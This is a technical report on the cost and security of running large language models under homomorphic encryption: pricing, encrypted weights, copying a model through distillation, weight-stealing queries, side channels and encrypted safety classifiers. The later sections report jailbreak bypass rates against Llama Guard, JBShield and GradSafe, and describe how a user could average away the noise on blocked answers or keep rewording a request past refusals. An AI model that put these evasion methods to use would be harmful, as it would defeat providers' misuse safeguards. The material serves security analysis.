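But Yang and Liu assume that the weights are public, and their method would not keep a developer's weights secret from the user. The user sees the result of every expert's matrix multiplication. Sending the vector (1, 0, 0, …) returns the first column of a weight matrix and (0, 1, 0, …) returns the second, so about 3,000 such vectors would reveal the whole matrix. The user also has to stay online and exchange data with the servers twice in each of the 24 layers. At about 9 MB per token, a 10,000-token sequence would need about 90 GB of traffic.

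### The price of an answer

Belfort estimates that Bel-0 could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar if several users shared a B200. That is $357 per million tokens. Dividing by 125 gives 22 tokens per dollar for a trillion-weight model, or about $446 for a 10,000-token answer.

In SemiAnalysis' comparison of two Nvidia systems running Kimi, serving the model without encryption costs $0.13 per million tokens on B200s when each user gets 64 tokens per second. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B come from SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — B200 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, and the unencrypted figure for the 8-billion-weight model comes from Faisal.

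| Model size | Unencrypted, per million tokens | Encrypted input, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | $0.18 | $357 (Belfort's estimate) |
| 70 billion weights | $0.07 to $0.10 | $3,100 (scaled) |
| 1 trillion weights | $0.13 | $44,600 (scaled) |

The unencrypted prices are not fully comparable, so the smallest model looks the most expensive. SemiAnalysis calculates what a large cloud company spends to own and run the hardware, which is $1.73 per hour for a B200. The company's customers would pay more. SemiAnalysis also counts input tokens, which take less computation than output tokens. The Kimi test used about eight input tokens for every output token. Assigning the whole cost to the output tokens would give a price of about $1.15 per million.

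On that basis, the encrypted answer would cost $446 and the unencrypted one about a cent, a ratio of about 39,000. Without the adjustment for input tokens, the ratio would be about 350,000. Much of the gap comes from hiding the routing, which requires running all of Kimi's experts and multiplies the work by 31. For a model without experts, Faisal's prices imply a ratio of about 2,000.

The $446 also depends on Belfort's estimate for shared GPUs. If the server handled one request at a time, as the Bel-0 preview does, eight B200s at $1.73 an hour each would cost about $2,800 over 8.5 days.

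Gentry's *Encrypted LLM Inference with Batching Across Users* presents a method that could lower the price of serving many users. An ordinary server collects vectors from many users into one matrix and multiplies them all by the weights at once. Encryption normally prevents this because each user has a different key. With Gentry's method, the server can combine ciphertexts under unrelated keys, and most of the computation in the batched multiplication is two ordinary matrix multiplications. The users don't need to communicate with each other.

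Batching across users might matter more for a trillion-weight model than for Bel-0. If weight matrices take half the time in an 8-billion-weight model and nothing else grows much, they take about 98% in a model 125 times as large. But the server still has to bootstrap and compute the nonlinear functions separately for each user, and that work also grows if it runs every expert. Batching also does little to shorten the wait for a single user.

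### Encrypting the weights

The estimates so far leave the developer's weights readable on the server. Encrypting them takes 32 bytes per weight for every limb, so a trillion weights would take 64 TB at the minimum of two limbs and almost 900 TB at the 28 limbs that Kanpak and Unat use for fresh ciphertexts.

Storing 64 TB in GPU memory would require about 356 B200s at 180 GB each, and more if each GPU also had to hold evaluation keys. At SemiAnalysis's price, 356 GPUs cost about $616 an hour, or $5.4 million a year, which is expensive but which a government could afford. Keeping the weights in ordinary memory and loading them into eight GPUs would be cheaper, but loading alone would take about two minutes per token.

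The method Yang and Liu use to compress encrypted tokens could also compress encrypted weights. One of the two parts of a fresh ciphertext is random, so the sender can replace it with a short seed from which the server regenerates it. This would halve the storage to 32 TB, but the server would have to regenerate the random parts each time it used the weights.

Encrypted weights also slow the arithmetic. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes four polynomial multiplications, while multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted weight takes two. The server must then use evaluation keys to convert the product of the two ciphertexts. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) reports that multiplications and the steps that follow them often take up most of the running time.

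The slowdown depends on how often the server has to do the conversion. If it could add up thousands of products first and convert only the sum, the conversion would hardly matter, and encrypting the weights would about double the time for the weight matrices. In Themis, multiplications between encrypted numbers took about 31 times as long as those with readable weights. Part of that comes from the way attention arranges its data, so 31 may be too high for weight matrices. Applying both factors to the 73.5 seconds gives a wide range:

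| | Twice as slow | 31 times as slow |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token on eight B200s | 147 s | 38 minutes |
| 10,000-token answer on eight B200s | 17 days | 264 days |
| 10,000-token answer on 356 B200s, divided perfectly | 9 hours | 6 days |
| Cost of that answer at $1.73 per GPU-hour | $5,700 | $88,000 |

The first two rows exclude the time to load the weights. The last two are optimistic because no published system divides one encrypted computation among hundreds of GPUs. The price assumes that the cluster serves one user at a time.

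Using separate keys for the developer and the beneficiary, instead of a shared key, would increase all these times. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a multiplication under two keys took three times as long as under one. If that applied to every multiplication by a weight, the slower estimate for eight GPUs would rise from 264 days to more than two years.

Encrypting the weights as well would rule out some methods that make encrypted-input inference faster, including Cerium's compression of repeated weights and Gentry's batching method, which is for weight matrices that the server can read. It would also require much more memory, and Trivedi already considers memory capacity a tighter limit than arithmetic speed for encrypted inference on small models.

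### What has run with encrypted weights

The measured systems are much too small to narrow this range.

| System | What it ran | What was encrypted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Digit classifier with three layers | Weights and input, under separate keys | About 1.8 seconds per image |
| *fhe-llm-demo* | Question answerer with a 65-token vocabulary | Weights and question | One correct four-position answer in a local test |
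| Shen and colleagues | Transformers with several experts | Input, and the selected expert's weights during the computation | Up to 3.8 times as fast as earlier joint-computation protocols |

Shen and colleagues come closest to a realistic language model and show that a transformer can multiply encrypted data by encrypted weights. But the server starts with all the weights in readable form and encrypts the selected ones only to hide the user's choice. The user's computer and the server also compute the nonlinear functions together, so we can learn little from the results about a server that has to bootstrap.

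Running a single Llama 3 8B layer with encrypted weights would be a more informative experiment. The layer's 218 million weights would take about 14 GB at two limbs, which fits on one GPU. Timing the same layer with unencrypted weights would then show whether encrypting the weights slows it by a factor closer to 2 or to 31.

### How much faster it would have to be

The required speedup depends on what the beneficiary wants to use the model for. Finishing a 10,000-token answer overnight, in 12 hours, allows 4.3 seconds per token. A conversation needs perhaps 10 tokens per second. Starting from the estimates for eight B200s, the required speedups are:

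| | Overnight answer | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the input encrypted | 17 times | 740 times |
| Weights encrypted, twice as slow | 34 times | 1,500 times |
| Weights encrypted, 31 times as slow | 530 times | 23,000 times |

More GPUs could supply part of this. You et al. ran Llama-3-8B 3.7 times as fast on eight H100s as on one, but a single bootstrap only 1.6 times as fast. They ran Cerium's encrypted program 6.3 times as fast on eight A100s as on one, an efficiency of 79%. A mixture of experts might divide among GPUs even better because the experts in a layer can run at the same time. Extra GPUs shorten the wait but don't make an answer cheaper. Special-purpose chips could reduce both the wait and the cost, although the fastest designs exist only in simulation and could not hold a model this large.

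Better software has made encrypted inference much faster in the past. You et al. ran THOR's encrypted program for BERT-Base 24 times as fast as its developers had on the same type of GPU, without changing the packing or the polynomials. Kanpak and Unat made GPT-2 small 8.7 times as fast, mainly by avoiding bootstraps. Bel-0 already benefits from years of such work, so another factor of 20 would be harder to achieve.

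A smaller model would also help. Belfort's next targets are models with 27 and 70 billion weights, which are 37 and 14 times smaller than a trillion-weight model. A 70-billion-weight model also avoids the problem of hidden routing if all its weights are active for every token. But a beneficiary promised the larger model would get a different and probably less capable one.

Suppose hardware and algorithms each bring another tenfold speedup, which is a guess but not an extreme one. Overnight answers would then be possible with encrypted inputs, and also with encrypted weights if the lower estimate of the slowdown is right. Conversations would still be too slow. Switching to a 70-billion-weight model would raise the total speedup to about 1,400 times, enough for conversations with encrypted inputs and almost enough with encrypted weights under the lower estimate. Under the higher estimate, the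 smaller model with encrypted weights would still be about 16 times too slow for a conversation.

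## Checking what encryption leaves exposed

Even if the encryption holds and the model runs fast enough to be useful, the user still reads the answers and can learn from them, and the provider still sees when requests arrive. Encryption also prevents the provider from seeing what people do with the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". They need only the answers, so encrypting the teacher's weights doesn't prevent distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

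A model can learn much more from answers that include the teacher model's reasoning than from final answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights solved 0.76% of a set of school maths problems before training, 3.43% after training on questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning from commercial models. On harder problems, the gain was small, from 11% without reasoning to between 12% and 16% with it.

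Copying a broad range of skills takes far more text. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the two larger campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens.

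In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, and two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one of several factors.

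Lambert also doubts that distillation matters so much. Lambert argues in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that its effect is shrinking because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which a student model has to do with its own output. The advisory says that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on it.

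### How slow encryption limits copying

The table shows how long one eight-GPU server would take to produce these amounts of text, handling one request at a time. The first row assumes 1,000 tokens per answer. The two speeds for a trillion-weight model are the previous section's estimate and the speed a conversation would need. Both assume that only the input is encrypted.

| Text to collect | Bel-0, 1.7 tokens per second | Trillion weights, 74 seconds per token | Trillion weights, 10 tokens per second |
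|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 answers (5 million tokens) | 34 days | 12 years | 6 days |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set (20 billion) | 370 years | 47,000 years | 63 years |
| Low estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax (150 billion) | 2,800 years | 350,000 years | 480 years |

Encrypted services are currently too slow for large-scale copying of a model. This limit would weaken in proportion to any speedup, and a user can also rent more machines. A hundred servers at conversation speed would produce 20 billion tokens in under eight months. The slowness offers no protection if the developer also sells ordinary access to the same model, because a copier would use that instead.

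A developer who helps decrypt every answer can count the answers without reading them, and could cap their number. But a cap that allows normal use also allows some copying of the model. If 1,000 employees of a ministry each asked five questions in a day, the ministry would collect 5,000 answers.

Encryption disables most of the subtler defences. The US agencies recommend looking for suspicious prompts and slightly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, and Anthropic looks for many variations of the same prompt. A server can't do any of this if it can't read the prompts. It can still see network addresses, payment methods and coordinated timing, and Anthropic used such evidence to trace the campaigns. This evidence helps identify a company hiding behind thousands of accounts, but it is little help in judging the intentions of a government that openly uses the access it was promised.

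Hiding the model's reasoning from the user would make the answers less useful for copying the model. Under encryption, though, the server can't see where the reasoning ends. It would have to reserve a fixed number of tokens for reasoning and return only the rest, or blank out the reasoning with an encrypted mask.

### Recovering some of the weights

Some outputs reveal actual weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) exploits a language model's last step, where a weight matrix turns a vector into a much longer list of token scores.

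For example, suppose the vector has two entries, *a* and *b*, and the matrix turns them into the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* for three tokens. The third score is the sum of the other two for every prompt. Anyone who collects a few lists of scores can find this pattern and use it to work out how many entries the vector has and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix. Llama-3-8B computes 128,256 scores from a vector with only 4,096 entries, so slightly more than 4,096 lists would be enough if the scores were exact. In user-assisted generation, the user decrypts one list for every token, so about 41 answers of 100 tokens would be enough. CKKS errors blur the pattern, so the real number might be higher.

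Returning only the chosen result makes it much harder for a user to recover part of the model. In *HE-OFT*, recovering a classifier's final layer takes 769 queries if the user gets the scores, and between 12,000 and 200,000 if the user gets only the label. Server-run generation also returns only the chosen tokens, but in Kanpak and Unat's system it still leaks a little, because the approximate one-hot vectors that the user receives can contain traces of other tokens' scores.

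Systems that give the user intermediate results are the most exposed. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) attacks designs in which the server shuffles these results to protect its weights. Its attack recovers the weights one layer at a time and needs only 5,712 queries for an image classifier with 270,000 weights. An earlier attack on a system that combined homomorphic encryption with joint computation took about 500 million queries for 11.7 million weights. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights would take over 300 billion queries. *RobPI* (2026) considers inference that runs entirely under FHE safer against layer-by-layer attacks, because the user sees only the final result.

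### Detecting misuse without reading the prompt

A provider that can't read prompts or answers can't tell whether someone is using the model to plan a cyberattack. An encrypted model still refuses the requests the original was trained to refuse. But users can try to get around the refusals with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks, and providers normally run separate safety classifiers to catch these.

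Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, ran three such classifiers under encryption alongside Llama-3-8B. They encrypted the user's input and left the weights of both the model and the classifiers readable to the server. The process has four steps:

1. The server runs the classifier on the encrypted prompt, or on encrypted values from inside the model, and gets an encrypted score.
2. A polynomial that approximates a comparison turns the score into an encrypted verdict *g*, close to 1 for safe and 0 for harmful.
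3. For each token of the answer, the server computes *g* × (the model's token) + (1 − *g*) × (a token from a prepared refusal).
4. The user decrypts the result and reads either the answer or the refusal.

Because *g* is never exactly 0, a user can sometimes see which token the model chose even when the answer is blocked. With a vocabulary of four tokens and *g* = 0.01, the user might decrypt (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99), where 0.99 marks the refusal and 0.01 marks the model's choice. The server therefore adds random noise to blocked answers, which might turn this one into (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The noise is different each time, so a user might be able to average it out by sending the same prompt hundreds or thousands of times.

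Min and colleagues tested 2,215 jailbreak prompts and conversations of six types. The first and third rows below are averages over the six types.

| | No classifier | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that got a harmful answer | 11.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| The same, for attacks spread over several messages | 16.3% | 16.2% | 16.3% | 16.2% |
| Jailbreaks the classifier let through | | 38.7% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
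| Harmless prompts refused | | 1.83% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Extra GPU memory | | 140 GiB | 5 GiB | 110 GiB |

Llama Guard is a separate language model that reads the prompt. JBShield and GradSafe look for signs of a jailbreak inside the main model, and in this test most of the attacks they blocked were ones the model would have refused anyway. The encrypted classifiers made the same decision as the unencrypted ones in 99.7% of cases, so the weak results come from the classifiers rather than the encryption.

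The classifiers did not delay the answer, because they ran on a second GPU while the first generated 200 tokens. Llama Guard can also share ciphertexts with the main model, which avoids the extra memory but halves the number of requests in a batch.

### Who should receive the verdict

In Min and colleagues' system, the provider never learns the verdict, but the user can guess it from the refusal. The provider therefore can't suspend someone who has triggered 500 refusals, and the user can keep rewording the request until it gets through.

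The parties could agree to decrypt only the classifier's verdict for the provider, which would require a shared key or the user's cooperation. At Llama Guard's false-positive rate, a million harmless prompts would produce about 18,000 false alarms, and the provider couldn't read any of the prompts to check. The beneficiary would also need to know what the classifier detects. A provider could replace a jailbreak detector with one that flags prompts about trade negotiations, and the user would see no difference. If the beneficiary runs the machine, with encrypted weights, it could leave the classifier out. Either side would need the kind of proof that verifiable FHE is meant to provide.

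*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that checks an AI agent's proposed action, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it. The user's computer turns the task and the proposed action into a list of numbers and encrypts it. An outside company compares the list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, and the verdict goes to the user. Comparing against 16 examples takes 0.176 seconds, which is fast because the system compares short lists instead of running a language model. On 1,252 test cases, SealCall scored 0.84 on F1, a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms (1 is perfect). It protects users from their own agents' mistakes but does not stop a user who wants to cause harm.

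### For and against a blind provider

Luo and colleagues give the privacy argument for hiding data from the provider. A safety check on an email with a price quotation may require access to internal costs, customers' names and earlier messages, and it exposes them to the provider even if the email is never sent. If a government used the same check, it could reveal draft legislation or military plans to a foreign company. A provider's promise not to look is hard to verify, and a court or an intelligence agency could force the provider to break it.

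The safety argument is that automatic checks miss a lot, and encryption prevents people from catching some of what they miss. Min and colleagues point out that an ordinary provider can read a suspicious conversation. That matters most for attacks spread over several messages, which all three classifiers let through at least 98.5% of the time. Under encryption, a provider also can't investigate after an incident or learn from new kinds of misuse.

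The developer's inability to see how the model is used adds little danger with Bel-0, since anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and run it unobserved. It is a much bigger problem for a frontier model with dangerous capabilities, which is also the kind of model whose weights a developer would most want to encrypt. As a compromise, the beneficiary could keep readable records of its own prompts and have an independent body in its own country inspect them. But the developer would have to trust that body, and a beneficiary that intended serious misuse could leave the relevant prompts out of the records.

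### What the provider can still see

Belfort acknowledges that each request reveals its time, size and originating network address to the server. Kanpak and Unat's system also reveals to the server the length of the prompt and the number of tokens to generate, because these determine the schedule of operations.

Even when prompts are encrypted, their length and timing can be revealing. A sudden rise in requests from a defence ministry at three in the morning suggests a crisis. Padding every prompt to the same length and always requesting the same number of tokens hides the lengths, and sending dummy requests at regular intervals hides the timing. But these measures require computationally intensive encrypted processing of text that nobody needs. A beneficiary that runs the model on its own machine avoids most of the exposure, but the developer still sees when and how often the model is used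 if it has to help decrypt the answers.

### The user's own computer

The user's software handles the prompt before encryption and holds the secret key. A malicious or badly written program could leak both, and homomorphic encryption would not prevent this. If the software is a web page that the provider can change at any time, the user still has to trust the provider. A government would do better to inspect the source code and build the program itself.

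Correct software can also leak secrets through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as its running time or power use. The server is a poor target because it holds no secret key and its operations don't depend on the hidden values. The machines that encrypt, decrypt or generate keys are the ones at risk.

In *RevEAL*, Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on SEAL, Microsoft's FHE library. They measured a device's power use while it encrypted a message with the BFV scheme. The program behaved slightly differently depending on whether each random error was positive, negative or zero, so they could work out the errors. Without the errors, learning with errors is just a set of linear equations, and a single measurement was enough to recover the whole message. According to The Hacker News (2022), SEAL has chosen its errors differently since version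 3.6, released in December 2020, but the researchers warned that newer versions might have another weakness.

An attacker needs physical access or a compromised machine to measure power use, so most users face little risk from this attack. Under joint control, the developer's decryption server is a more attractive target because it uses the same key for every answer, and that key decrypts all the weights. Ghaleb and Buchanan (2025), who reviewed side-channel attacks on homomorphic encryption, note that practical implementations are still fairly new and can leak keys or readable data even when the mathematics is secure. Pelissier's *New Key-Recovery Attacks Against FHE* also describes attacks on SEAL, OpenFHE and Lattigo that work if the attacker has slightly more power than the standard security definition allows, as with the leakage from decrypted CKKS results.

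### Questions for a proposed deployment

- Are the prompts encrypted, the weights, or both, and who holds each key?
- Does the user decrypt only the chosen tokens, or also scores and intermediate results?
- How many tokens could one user collect in a year, and who can enforce a limit?
- Who chooses the safety classifier, who learns its verdict, and how can the other side check that it ran?
- What do the timing and size of requests reveal, and who pays for hiding them?
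- Who wrote the user's software, and can the user inspect it and build it independently?
- Which machines hold keys, and has anyone tested them for side channels?
- Who can refuse to decrypt an answer, and what can the beneficiary do about it?
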